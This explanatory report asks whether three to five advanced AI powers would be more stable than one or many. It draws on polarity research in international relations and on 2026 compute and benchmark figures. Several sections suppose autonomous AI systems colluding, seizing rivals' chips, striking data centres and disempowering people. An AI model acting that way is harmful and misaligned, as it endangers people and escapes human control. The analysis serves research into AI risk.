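# Would three to five advanced AI systems make a more stable world than one or many?

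## What is being compared, and what does "stable" mean?

Polarity is the number of great powers in the world at a given time. Scholars of international relations call a world with one great power unipolar, two bipolar, three tripolar and several multipolar. This report also counts tripolar worlds as multipolar. Scholars have disagreed for more than sixty years about which kind of world is the most stable.

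The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Advanced AI may become as powerful as a great power, whether a government or company controls it or it acts on its own. It will then matter how many separate holders of that power there are. One intuition favours a handful, say three to five, because each would watch the others and none could take over. Another is that they would race, fight, or make deals at everyone else's expense. Governments can't easily stay out of this, because some of their decisions affect how many holders there are. They can merge AI projects or keep them apart, and they can use export controls to hold back a foreign rival, as the United States does with chips for China.

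No AI system has held that much power, so the argument relies heavily on the history of states. How good that evidence is depends on what one counts and what "stable" means.

### Who counts as a pole

A pole is an actor that no other can defeat without heavy losses and whose choices shape everyone else's. In *Unrest Assured* (2011), a study of the world after the Cold War, the political scientist Nuno Monteiro calls a state a "major power" if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war against anybody. Every nuclear-armed state qualifies, including North Korea. But North Korea is not a pole, because its choices do not shape everyone else's.

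Poles can be strong in different ways, so a large lead on one measure doesn't determine how many poles there are. Monteiro does not count Napoleonic France as a sole great power, because it was much weaker than Britain at sea. He does not count the United States of 1945–49 as one either, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

In a unipolar world, the other states still run their own foreign policies. Monteiro reserves the word "hegemon" for a power that can control the external behaviour of all the others. People who worry about a single superintelligent AI usually have a hegemon in mind, so the history of unipolar worlds is a looser guide to that case than it might seem.

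### States, companies, AI systems

Poles can be states, companies, or AI systems that act for themselves, and in late 2026 the number of poles is different for each.

Among states, the usual count of leading AI powers is two. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar. The United States produced forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. By May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. Those shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), whose dataset covers more than 500 machines, and they are old for this field.

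More recent hardware figures look worse for China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, for the research group Epoch AI. They put it at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip used as the common unit), or about 7 percent of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

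The gap also looks unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's data page *Huawei Horinger* projects growth to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI also reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, the record would more than quadruple by early 2028.

The gap between the United States and China is much smaller when measured by data-centre power capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all data centres, AI or not, at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, a ratio of little more than two to one. China has the electricity and the buildings but lacks chips. Huawei's 910C delivers about three-quarters of an H100's performance, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 deliver two and a half times as much as an H100. Huawei also makes far fewer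 chips than Nvidia. Taking performance and volume together, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

China still counts as a pole, though partly for reasons that have little to do with AI. It has nuclear weapons, and nobody could defeat it without heavy losses, however its AI models score on benchmarks. A count of two poles among states therefore reflects the general balance of power at least as much as it reflects AI.

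Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies in China produce competitive models. One is Meituan, a food-delivery firm that trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. Its scores from October and November 2026 show how the leading developers compare.

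| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | United States | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | United States | 60 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 32 |

*Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports the top score. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above a predecessor that had scored 57, which gives OpenAI a score of 62.

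The order at the top is a poor measure of power, because three companies that overtake one another within a fortnight are close to equals. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Google's best model had 50. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) reports that Google led with 60 in the first week of November. Anthropic retook the lead on 9 November.

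It is harder to say how far the Chinese developers trail them. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is 19 points behind the leader, yet in October it had the best score of any model on one of the nine evaluations, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. On scientific workflows, it did about half as well as the leaders. The measured gap also depends a good deal on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced part of its index, the leader's margin over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. (An open-weight model is one whose developer releases, or plans to release, its trained parameters, or weights, for download.) The state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), reported a gap of around 3 percent that same month, the lowest on record.

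Most of the commentary that Gul describes puts the lag (how long a second AI system trails the first) at weeks or months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that it could grow to up to nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "some months". Whether a developer that far behind could survive as a separate power depends on how quickly the leader can turn its lead into a decisive advantage.

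The count among companies is therefore three, or four or five if we include the best of the followers. This is the layer where "three to five" describes what already exists.

No AI system today acts for itself. Current models work for long stretches without help, but on other people's hardware and for other people's purposes.

### When many copies are one actor

If AI systems became powers in their own right, counting them would get harder, because a developer can run a vast number of copies of one model at once. It isn't obvious whether those copies would be one actor or many.

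France counts as one actor in a war, even though its tens of millions of people have different wishes, because its government can commit them all to one course of action. Copies of a model likewise form one actor when they have the same goal and can act together to achieve it, but identical weights guarantee neither the shared goal nor the ability to act together.

Every copy may have an aim with the same wording, such as "keep me running" or "win for my client", but "me" and "my client" refer to a different copy or client each time. Two such copies are rivals in the ordinary sense if they work for rival firms or compete for the same chips. If every copy instead wants the same state of the world, such as a certain company prospering, they have no reason to fight, except perhaps over the means.

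Copies of an AI system can coordinate easily if they share a communication channel. Without one, they may still coordinate, since each can estimate what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place. These estimates become less reliable as the copies' instructions and information diverge, so a million instances that start out as one actor might later become several.

A ranking can also overstate the number of poles. Models from different developers could act as a single bloc if they had compatible aims and some way of making deals, in which case the top three models would form one pole. Open weights also make poles harder to count. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available for download in early November, as Souissi reports, and anyone with enough hardware can now run it for their own purposes, so this one model has an unknown number of controllers.

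### Three meanings of "stable"

An arrangement of powers can be stable in at least three senses:

- Durability: the number of poles stays the same over time.
- Peace between poles: the poles do not fight one another.
- Human safety: the poles neither disempower people nor kill them in the course of their conflicts.

In a 1964 article on the bipolar world of the Cold War, Kenneth Waltz, whose work shaped much of the debate about polarity, defined a system's stability by its durability and "the peacefulness of adjustment within it". In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he dropped peace and kept durability. In 1993 he called the earlier conflation of the two a mistake that he had "since corrected". In 1999 William Wohlforth returned to the 1964 definition to argue that American predominance was both lasting and peaceful. Monteiro, who traces this history in a footnote, responds by giving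 up the word "stability" altogether.

The bipolar world of the Cold War was peaceful in the sense that its two poles never fought a war against each other, but it wasn't durable, because the Soviet Union collapsed and left only one pole. A theorist who uses "stable" to mean both peaceful and durable can therefore count the same forty-odd years as a success or as a failure.

Counting only wars between poles can make a unipolar world look more stable than it is. Such wars are impossible when there is only one pole, but that pole can still fight others, as the United States did in thirteen of the twenty-two years that Monteiro examines.

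This literature seldom treats human safety as a separate sense of stability. States consist of people, and a government usually has some reason to keep its own population alive and productive. An AI system might have no such reason, so with AI, human safety has to be considered separately. Even among states, human safety can fail while durability and peace between poles hold. Europe's order was stable in both of those senses from 1871 to 1914, when the list of great powers hardly changed and no two of them went to war with each other in Europe. In those same decades, European governments divided up Africa, largely by negotiating among themselves and giving Africans next to no say, and by 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

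Even if several AI systems would deter one another from war, it would take a further argument to show that people would be safe.

Peace between poles can break down through a first strike, which may be preventive or preemptive. A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when a power sabotages a rival's half-built data centre because it expects to lose its lead when the site opens in two years. A preemptive strike is made in the belief that the rival is about to attack, as when a power disables the rival's servers tonight because it expects a cyberattack tomorrow. The distinction matters because good evidence that the rival has no hostile plans would reduce the fear of an attack tomorrow, but would do little to reduce the fear of what the rival will be able to do in two years.

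### What the analogy with states needs

Lessons from the history of states apply to AI only where AI actors share the features that produced those lessons. The actors have to be separate and able to hurt one another, with no higher authority that can enforce peace or hold them to their agreements.

The United States and China meet all of these conditions, with or without AI. Companies, so far, mostly don't. They are less separate than a ranking suggests. For example, SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, owns the data centre Colossus 1, and Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the data centre's user. Companies are also subject to governments. In a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons in late 2025 and early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal takes the episode as a sign that no settled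 balance exists between the firms and the state, and it leaves open who would prevail if a company had far stronger AI. But no great power is subject to a higher authority that can do the same to it. In China, a policy of military-civil fusion speeds the flow of AI from companies to the armed forces, so in a war dozens of Chinese developers may well amount to one pole.

This is a problem for the hopeful version of the question, because the layer where one can already count three to five is the one that least resembles a world of states. AI systems acting for themselves could resemble it more closely, provided their aims really differed and no government could still overrule them. They would also need ways to do one another serious damage, such as cyberattacks, weapons, or control over the chips and electricity that the others run on. Rivals without such means can only outcompete one another,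 so the history of markets is a better guide to how they would behave than the history of wars.

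## Have great powers fought more often when there were more of them?

Political scientists have three main theories about this, and each theory favours a different number of powers.

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two powers to several. When there are only two camps, every quarrel divides the world along the same line, and each side comes to regard the other as the enemy. With more powers, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next, so enmities have less chance to harden. Deutsch and Singer also argued that a government has limited attention, and each additional power draws some of it away from the others. If a government has to give a rival some minimum share of its attention before the two drift towards war, enough powers would push every rivalry below that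 minimum. Divided attention should also slow arms races, in which two countries arm because each sees the other arming.

Waltz started from the same fact about attention and reached the opposite conclusion. A government that has to watch several rivals will misjudge some of them, and misjudgements cause wars. Waltz (2000) later wrote that uncertainty about who is stronger multiplies as the number of states grows, and that it is hard to estimate how well coalitions will hold together. Two superpowers can judge each other more easily. During the Cold War, each could also strike back after a nuclear attack, and each was strong enough to restrain its own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956.

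Wohlforth's 1999 article *The Stability of a Unipolar World* argues that a world with one dominant power is stable. The American lead after the Cold War was so large that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against the United States, so no state would fight over first place. Weaker states would also have less reason to fight one another, since the side the dominant power backed would almost certainly win.

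These theories are partly about different kinds of war. A change in the number of powers could make wars over first place rarer and wars caused by miscalculation more common. In that case, each theory would be partly right, and the total number of wars could rise or fall.

### Counting pairs

The simplest reason to expect more war among more powers is that more pairs of them could fight. N powers make N(N−1)/2 pairs, which is 1 pair for two powers, 3 for three, 6 for four and 10 for five. A power that divides its attention evenly among its N−1 rivals gives each of them 1/(N−1) of that attention.

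Suppose each pair of powers has a 1 percent chance of going to war in a given year, independently of the other pairs. With n pairs, the chance of at least one war that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 percent for two powers (one pair) and 9.6 percent for five (ten pairs).

Deutsch and Singer's argument implies that the risk per pair would fall below 1 percent as the number of powers grew, and the dispute is about how fast. For five powers to be as safe as two, the risk per pair would have to fall to about a tenth of its original level. For four powers, it would have to fall to a sixth, and for three, to a third.

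Whether divided attention could achieve this depends on how wars start. The table compares three simple assumptions.

| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Yearly chance of war if every pair's risk stays at 1% | If risk falls with one side's attention | If risk falls with both sides' attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | all | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.75% |
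| 4 | 6 | 1/3 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.66% |
| 5 | 10 | 1/4 | 9.6% | 2.5% | 0.62% |

If one hostile and attentive government is enough to start a war, the risk per pair falls in proportion to 1/(N−1). The total risk still rises with the number of powers, although each power's own risk of being in a war stays at about 1 percent. If both governments have to fixate on each other, as in an arms race, the risk per pair falls in proportion to 1/(N−1)², and the total falls a little. So the argument from attention works best for wars that grow out of mutual alarm, and badly for planned attacks, because a distracted victim is an easier target.

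Governments also don't spread their attention evenly. In a crisis, a government with four rivals may think about only one of them for weeks.

This arithmetic's weakest assumption is that pairs fight independently. In *War in the Modern Great Power System*, Levy (2014, first published 1983) found that between 1495 and 1975 a new war was most likely while another was already under way, and that this effect disappeared once the first war ended. Disputes also get worse when third parties join. In *The Role of Small Powers in the Outbreak of Great Power War*, Sweijs (2010) cites a review of 634 militarised disputes in the twentieth century. About three-quarters involved only two parties, and these were among the least likely to escalate.

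If wars cluster like this and the average risk per pair stays the same, the chance of at least one war in a given year is lower than in the table. But a war that does break out is more likely to draw in several powers.

### Five centuries of wars

Levy's *War and Peace*, a later review of research on the causes of war, reports that great powers have fought one another about once a decade on average over the past five centuries. These wars became rarer but far more destructive over time. There were only three in the twentieth century and arguably none after 1945, the longest great-power peace in 500 years. Comparing an early period with many powers to a late one with two therefore risks mistaking this trend for an effect of the number of powers.

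The longest comparison, Thompson's *Polarity, the Long Cycle, and Global Power Warfare* (1986), classified each of the 490 years from 1494 to 1983 as unipolar, near-unipolar, bipolar or multipolar, and measured the warfare between global powers. War was least likely in unipolar and near-unipolar years, slightly more likely in bipolar years and much more likely in multipolar years. ("Unipolar" here must mean that one state was well ahead of the other global powers, since a sole global power would have had none to fight.) This order was less reliable within shorter periods, and in some of them war was as likely in bipolar years as in multipolar ones.

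*A comparative test of theories of polarity and conflict* (2009), a University of Alabama thesis, found the same order using a different method, which applies several scholars' definitions of polarity within one research design. It looks at conflict between pairs of states, so it bears on the dispute about risk per pair. If its result holds for pairs of great powers in particular, each pair was at greater risk when there were more poles, whereas Deutsch and Singer's argument requires that risk to fall.

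Studies disagree more about the size of wars. In *International Subsystems*, Haas (1970) compared historical systems of states in Europe, Asia and Hawaii, and found that multipolar systems had more wars but that wars in bipolar systems lasted longer.

Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) found nearly the reverse after separating two kinds of bipolarity that earlier writers had treated as one. Power is bipolar when two states are far stronger than the rest, and alliances are bipolar when nearly every state belongs to one of two camps. During the Second World War alliances were bipolar but power was not, because Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed one another to defeat the Axis. By the early 1970s power was still bipolar, but the two camps had loosened. From 1815 to 1965 the two kinds of bipolarity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

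Wayman assessed the four to eight major powers roughly every five years. Wayman classed power as bipolar if the two strongest held more than half of the group's combined capabilities. For each assessment, Wayman measured the wars of the following five years in nation-months. A nation-month is one country at war for one month.

Power was multipolar for 34 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the wars began in those years. War was slightly less frequent under multipolar power, though the difference was not significant. But the wars were much bigger. Three-quarters of them were of high magnitude, including both world wars, while three-quarters of the wars under bipolar power were of low magnitude. Wayman's explanation is that a power that depends on its allies can't easily refuse to follow them into a war. The correlation between multipolar power and larger wars is weaker with other cut-offs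 for "bipolar" and "large", but its direction stays the same.

*The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* provides some support for this. Using five measures of polarity and data on wars from 1816 to 1992, it finds that wars were longer on average when there were more poles. This agrees with Wayman and contradicts Haas. Longer wars are also roughly what one would expect if wars among many powers cluster, as the arithmetic of pairs suggested they might.

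The results for alliances are more mixed. In the twentieth century, warfare fell when the major powers became less tightly grouped into blocs (a correlation of −0.56 between the two changes), which fits the part of Deutsch and Singer's theory that concerns cross-cutting ties. In the nineteenth century, however, looser alliances preceded more war. Wayman suspects that rising hostility made governments leave their blocs to keep their options open and then led to war, but had no data to test this.

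### The same number of powers, with different results

In 1816 there were five major powers: Austria, Britain, France, Prussia and Russia. The century that followed was exceptionally peaceful by the standards of the five centuries Levy studied. Monteiro counts eight major powers by 1914, but the First World War is weak evidence against larger numbers because the added powers, Italy, Japan and the United States, had no leading part in its outbreak. The original five, with Prussia now the core of a united Germany, were all at war by 6 August 1914, so their number wasn't what had kept them mostly at peace before.

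One candidate is the balance between attack and defence. In *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, Hopf (1991) tested Waltz's theory outside the three cases Waltz had relied on, which were the Cold War and the years before each world war. Hopf studied Europe between 1495 and 1559, which changed from a multipolar system to a bipolar one in about 1521. If Waltz was right, Europe should then have become clearly more stable, but Hopf found about the same level of instability before and after the change.

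The offence-defence balance explained this better, since it hardly changed between the two periods. Hopf uses the term broadly to cover military technology, how easily a conqueror can turn captured resources into further strength, and what leaders believe about the advantages of attacking. Hopf also applies this explanation to the Cold War, arguing that its stability may have owed more to how hard it was to attack successfully than to the number of superpowers.

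Midlarsky replied in *Polarity and International Stability* that the effect of polarity depends on scarcity. This would explain both Hopf's sixteenth-century result and the greater conflict in the multipolar periods of the early seventeenth and early twentieth centuries. Both proposals fit the sixteenth century, so we can't use that case to choose between them.

Hopf's alternative is also less well supported than its popularity might suggest. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) points out that the First World War has been both the main source of hypotheses about offensive advantage and their main test. A theory will naturally fit the case that inspired it. Hopf's comparison is valuable because it comes from a different century, but it is only one comparison.

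Cooperation among the major powers may also matter. Research on the years 1816 to 2007 found that a more peaceful world required both concentrated power and this kind of cooperation. The researchers scored cooperation for each year. They added one point if most major powers belonged to a common security organisation or had recently met in a congress, and another if most belonged to an alliance that wasn't aimed at any other major power. They subtracted a point and a half if some major powers had teamed up against another.

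The years from 1816 to 1822, when the victors over Napoleon brought defeated France back into their councils, got the highest possible score. The years from 1950 to 1970 got the lowest, yet the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war. Joint management may help explain why five powers could coexist in 1820, but something else must have kept the peace in 1960.

### One dominant power

Evidence on unipolar worlds has to come from wars other than those between great powers. Monteiro counts every interstate war that involved at least one great power. The thirteen years the United States spent at war after the Cold War came from four such wars, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The table gives Monteiro's figures, except for the last column, which divides the length of each period by the number of wars.

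| Period | Great powers | Wars involving a great power | Share of great-power years at war | Wars per great power per year | One new war every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1945 | 5 to 8 | 33 | 18% | 4.2% | 4 years |
| 1946–1989 | 2 | 3 | 16% | 3.4% | 15 years |
| 1990–2011 | 1 | 4 | 59% | 18.2% | 5½ years |

New wars involving a great power were most frequent per calendar year when there were five to eight great powers, and least frequent, by a wide margin, when there were two. A world with one great power looks more than four times as warlike as either of these when measured by great-power years instead. A great-power year is one year for one great power, so a calendar year with six great powers counts as six. This measure describes the experience of an average great power.

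Counting by calendar year is a better guide to how many powers there should be than averaging per power, because the harm people suffer depends on the wars that happen, not on how many there are per power. The figures for one power cover only four wars, too few to support a conclusion either way. Monteiro also considers the unipolar era too short to test a theory on.

Wohlforth (2012) rejected Monteiro's measure as "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" Both began as wars between states and soon became counterinsurgencies, which together accounted for well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. By other measures, such as war deaths or the chance that a given state is at war, Wohlforth considered the years after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century.

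That judgement predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Scholars also disagree about whether the world is still unipolar. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* counts China, Russia and the United States as three poles today. But Wohlforth's objection to the measure still holds, because the United States can be at war more often while the world has less war.

The best evidence on American behavior comes from Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft (2025), in *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention*. They used a dataset of American interventions abroad from 1776 to 2019 that includes threats and displays of force as well as fighting, so their result doesn't depend on just four wars. They compared the Cold War with the years after 1990, using a statistical model that accounts for the effect of earlier interventions on later ones, and found that interventions became significantly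 more frequent after 1990. They add that the same may not be true of the international system as a whole, so Wohlforth's view could still be right.

Monteiro argues that such a pattern arises because a weak state threatened by the only great power has no other great power to turn to. When there are two or more great powers, a weak state can often find a protector. This makes attacking the weak state riskier, but can also turn a local quarrel into a confrontation between great powers. Wohlforth doubts that protectors make weak states safer on balance, because alliances can spread and prolong wars, and reliable guarantees of protection are scarce however many great powers there are.

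Wohlforth also conceded a gap in the 1999 argument. A large lead in power doesn't by itself keep the other major states from fighting one another, because the dominant power might choose not to provide security in the most important regions.

### Why the results conflict

After reviewing this literature, Sweijs concluded that no clear link between polarity and great-power war had emerged, and that researchers using different methods had reached different results about systems with one, two and many great powers. One difficulty is that history contains far fewer independent cases than the datasets seem to. Thompson's data cover 490 years, but those years aren't independent of each other, because the same powers, quarrels and weapons persist from one year to the next. Monteiro's figures cover only one multipolar, one bipolar and one unipolar period.

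Even the most striking case is weaker evidence than it looks. The United States and the Soviet Union did not fight a war against each other in the 44 years from 1946 to 1989. If their risk of war had been 5 percent a year, half the five-century average for all great powers, they would still have had about a 10 percent chance of avoiding war for that long. At 1 percent a year, the chance would have been about 64 percent. The long peace therefore makes a low risk more plausible, but it doesn't show whether the risk was low enough to count as safe.

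Researchers also classify the same years differently. Wayman counts about two-thirds of the years from 1815 to 1965 as having bipolar power. At most twenty of those years came after 1945, so most of Wayman's bipolar years fall in a period that Monteiro treats as multipolar throughout. Thompson finds unipolar years before 1983, while Monteiro considers the unipolar world after the Cold War unprecedented.

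Some definitions also give odd results. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted clusters of allies among all states, not only the major powers, and found more war in the twentieth century when there were more possible pairs of clusters. Wayman points out that one of the eleven clusters in 1960 consisted of Finland and Mongolia. Including it raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as much as including NATO would have. The 1950s were among the most multipolar decades on record by this measure, but the most bipolar since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's own measure of alliances.

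The number of great-power wars also depends on which states count as great powers. Sweijs calls the Korean War a great-power war, which makes sense if China was a great power when it fought the United States. Monteiro counts only the United States and the Soviet Union as great powers in those years, so by that definition the war involved a great power but was not a war between two.

Nuclear weapons make the post-war evidence especially hard to interpret. The two-power world and the nuclear age began at almost the same time, so we can't tell from that period alone which of them kept the peace. Waltz's theory includes both, since it relies on each superpower's ability to strike back. Earlier periods with two leading powers can help separate the two explanations, but the evidence from them is mixed. Hopf found no gain in stability when sixteenth-century Europe became bipolar, and some of the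 periods Thompson classed as bipolar were as violent as the multipolar ones. The years Wayman classed as bipolar, most of them before 1945, did have smaller wars. The pre-nuclear record therefore provides much weaker support than the Cold War for the view that two-power systems are more stable.

The evidence leans towards concentrated power, with Thompson, the 2009 thesis and the research on 1816–2007 all finding more peace under it and Wayman finding smaller wars. The four studies count some of the same wars, so together they are much weaker evidence than four independent studies would be. They also provide little evidence about exact numbers of powers. Wayman's data never include fewer than four major powers, even in the Cold War, so "bipolar power" there means that two states stood out among four or more. We can't infer from that whether three equal powers would be safer than five.

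### What carries over to AI

The theories are easier to apply to AI than the averages are, because we can ask whether each mechanism would still work. The argument from attention assumes that attention is scarce. Presidents and chief executives have little to spare, so the argument may still apply to states and companies that control AI. But an AI system acting for itself could assign thousands of copies to each rival. With five such systems, no rivalry would fade for lack of attention, so the column in which every pair keeps its full risk would be more realistic.

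More attention should also reduce the miscalculations that worried Waltz, but perhaps not by much, because even thousands of analysts can't make up for information that is hidden or out of date. Governments could count a rival's warships while they were still under construction, but a developer can train a much stronger model without outsiders knowing what it can do. The lead among American companies has also changed hands within a fortnight, so information that is a month old may no longer be accurate.

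Wayman's distinction between power and alliances applies directly to AI. A ranking of AI models gives some indication of how power is distributed, but not of who would side with whom. Five AI powers split into two hostile camps would be in a very different position from five with ties that cut across every dispute. The twentieth-century evidence gives some reason to prefer cross-cutting ties, though the nineteenth-century evidence is a reason to be careful about that conclusion.

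Hopf's result suggests that the effect of AI on attack and defence could matter more than the number of AI powers. Deutsch and Singer explicitly set aside radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, and advanced AI might bring such a change. If AI let one actor disable another's data centres or nuclear forces without warning, experience from periods when attack was difficult would be of little use, whether there were two powers or five.

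Making defence somewhat easier may not help either. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a strong advantage, because a small arsenal is then enough to deter. They do worse when offence has a strong advantage because war is likely, though the wars tend to be short and do comparatively little damage. They do worst in between, where they must arm heavily to deter each other. If offence starts with a strong advantage, a modest improvement in defence could therefore leave both states worse off.

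That ranking concerns the welfare of states. A short war fought by AI systems might do the winner little harm and still leave people with no say in what the winner does next, so a strong offensive advantage could easily be the worst case for human safety.

The evidence on dominant powers also matters for human safety, because people could end up in the position of Monteiro's weak states. If one AI system held most of the power and used it against them, they would have no other system to ask for protection. With several systems, they might find a protector if at least one system had a reason to take their side.

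## Is three more dangerous than four or five?

Most research on polarity counts a system of three great powers as multipolar, so the averages for "several powers" combine systems of three with systems of five or eight. The theorists who have studied three-power systems separately disagree about whether three is the safest number or the most dangerous.

### Why a bystander would have to step in

Suppose A, B and C are equally strong and A attacks B. If C stays out and A wins, C will face a rival twice its size and have no one left to ally with. C therefore has to help B. A can predict this, so it has little reason to attack.

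Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986) builds a formal game around this kind of reasoning. A simplified version shows how the reasoning can protect a power even when both of the others attack it. Suppose each power has 100 units of resources and the stronger side always wins. A power with more than 150 units, half the total, can then defeat the other two together. Now A and B attack C. If A absorbs C's resources faster than B does and is about to pass 150, B has to stop attacking C and turn on A before A can defeat them both, and C will help. C survives, though smaller. How much of C remains depends on how quickly the attackers absorb resources and how long B takes to redirect its forces. Wagner mentions the American and Soviet quarrel over dividing Germany as a possible example.

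Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five powers could all be stable, and that in one well-defined sense three was the most stable number. Unequal distributions of power were more stable than equal ones. Wagner also found that states might become less secure if they got better at making binding agreements. C survived because A and B could not bind themselves to split it evenly. If they could, C would be eliminated and A and B would each have 150 units, so neither could defeat the other.

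Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *System stability and the balance of power*, argue that three powers are also more stable than two, because when one of two powers weakens, there is no third to restore the balance.

In this literature, a "stable" system is only one in which every state can guarantee its own survival, as Van Belle (1998) explains in *Balance of Power and System Stability*. States in a stable system may still fight and lose territory. Under a stricter standard, resource stability, each state can also keep everything it has. Niou and colleagues found that both kinds are possible. Wagner found that some distributions of power also bring peace, but the claim that three is the most stable number is about survival, so it is more relevant to durability than to peace between poles.

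With AI, the bystander might not have time to react. Armies needed months or years to conquer a province and longer to gain any strength from it. An AI system that broke into a rival's data centres might be running its own copies on the captured chips within hours, before a third system had decided what to do. Two AI systems might also be able to prove to each other that they would split a third system's chips evenly and stop there. Such a binding agreement would leave the third without the protection that C had.

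### Why any two would be a threat to the third

Randall Schweller, whose *Deadly Imbalances* (1998) is the main study of tripolar systems, considers the same three equal powers much less safe. Any two can crush the third, with 200 units of power against 100, and the victim can't recruit help because its only possible allies are the attackers. Each power therefore has to treat any cooperation between the other two as a threat to its existence.

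Wagner and Schweller differ mainly over how far ahead attackers look. Wagner's attackers think about how the spoils will be divided before they have won. If real attackers quarrel over the spoils only after winning, the quarrel comes too late to save the victim.

With three equal powers, two can agree to attack the third, and nobody is left to stop them. With four, the remaining power can join the victim and make it two against two. With five, the two bystanders and the victim can outnumber the attackers three to two. Three powers acting together can still overwhelm the remaining one or two, but someone has to organise them.

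Yalem (1972), in *Tripolarity and the international system*, used the argument from the number of pairs and also argued that arms control is harder to negotiate and enforce among three powers than between two. Each power may also want enough weapons to fight one rival and still deter the other. If all three try to match the combined strength of the other two, they can't all succeed, however much they build. These are good reasons to prefer two powers to three, but they apply at least as strongly to four or five.

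More parties can also make a peaceful settlement harder to find. In the standard model of bargaining between two states, there is always some deal that both prefer to war, and they fight only if one misjudges the other or can't be trusted to keep the deal. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, added a third state and found that war could happen even without either problem.

A small example based on Gallop's model shows why. Three equally strong powers are bargaining over a common policy on a scale from 0 to 1. They want 0, ½ and 1, and the winner of any war imposes the policy it wants. If the powers at 0 and 1 were alone, each would expect a war to produce ½ on average, so both would accept ½ and avoid the losses from fighting. But with the middle power present, the power at 0 can attack it instead and expect ¼ on average. Unless the losses from war are large, the power at 0 will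 reject anything much above ¼. For the same reason, the power at 1 will reject anything much below ¾. All three will accept the same policy over any two-way war only if fighting would hurt each of them at least as much as moving the policy ¼ further from what it wants.

Peace then depends on whether the bystander would join a war, as it did for Wagner. Peace can hold in this example because the power at 1 would rather join a war between the other two than let them fight it out alone, and the attacker can get no better than ½ from a three-way war. Gallop also found combinations of strength, cost and preference in which the bystander stays out, and others in which all three fight.

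This trouble arises in disputes about policy. But if the three are dividing something like territory, Gallop's model always has a division that none of them would fight to change. AI powers might therefore find it easier to divide chips than to agree on a rule that binds them all, such as a limit on how fast any of them may improve its models.

Gallop also reports that about 2 percent of militarised disputes between states became wars when there were two parties, about 10 percent when there were three, and 15 percent when there were more than two. The last group includes the three-party disputes, so the rate for disputes with four or more parties must have been above 15 percent. Some of the increase is probably because serious disputes draw in more states, but these figures show no peak in danger at three.

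### Nine, six and three

*Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, by the political scientist Dylan Motin, takes an example from Schweller with three unequal powers. A has a strength of 9, B has 6 and C has 3. Two of them defeat the third and divide its resources in proportion to their own strength.

| Winning alliance | A ends with | B ends with | C ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10.8 | 7.2 | 0 |
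| A and C | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| B and C | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The two weaker powers, B and C, do best together. B finishes first with 12 instead of second with 7.2. C gets 6 instead of 4.5, and its surviving rival is twice as strong as C instead of three times as strong.

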